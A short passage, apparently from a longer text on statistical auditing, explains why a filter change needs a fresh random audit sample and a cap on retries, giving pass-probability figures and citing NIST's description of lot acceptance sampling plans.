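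After any change to the filter, the audit needs a new random sample, since the old one influenced the change. The rule should also limit the number of attempts. A batch with 15% bad revisions has a 9% chance of passing one audit, but a 38% chance of passing at least one of five if the changes have no effect. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes plans that allow the inspector to take another sample when the first result is unclear, but the extra sample and its cut-offs are part of the rule from the start.
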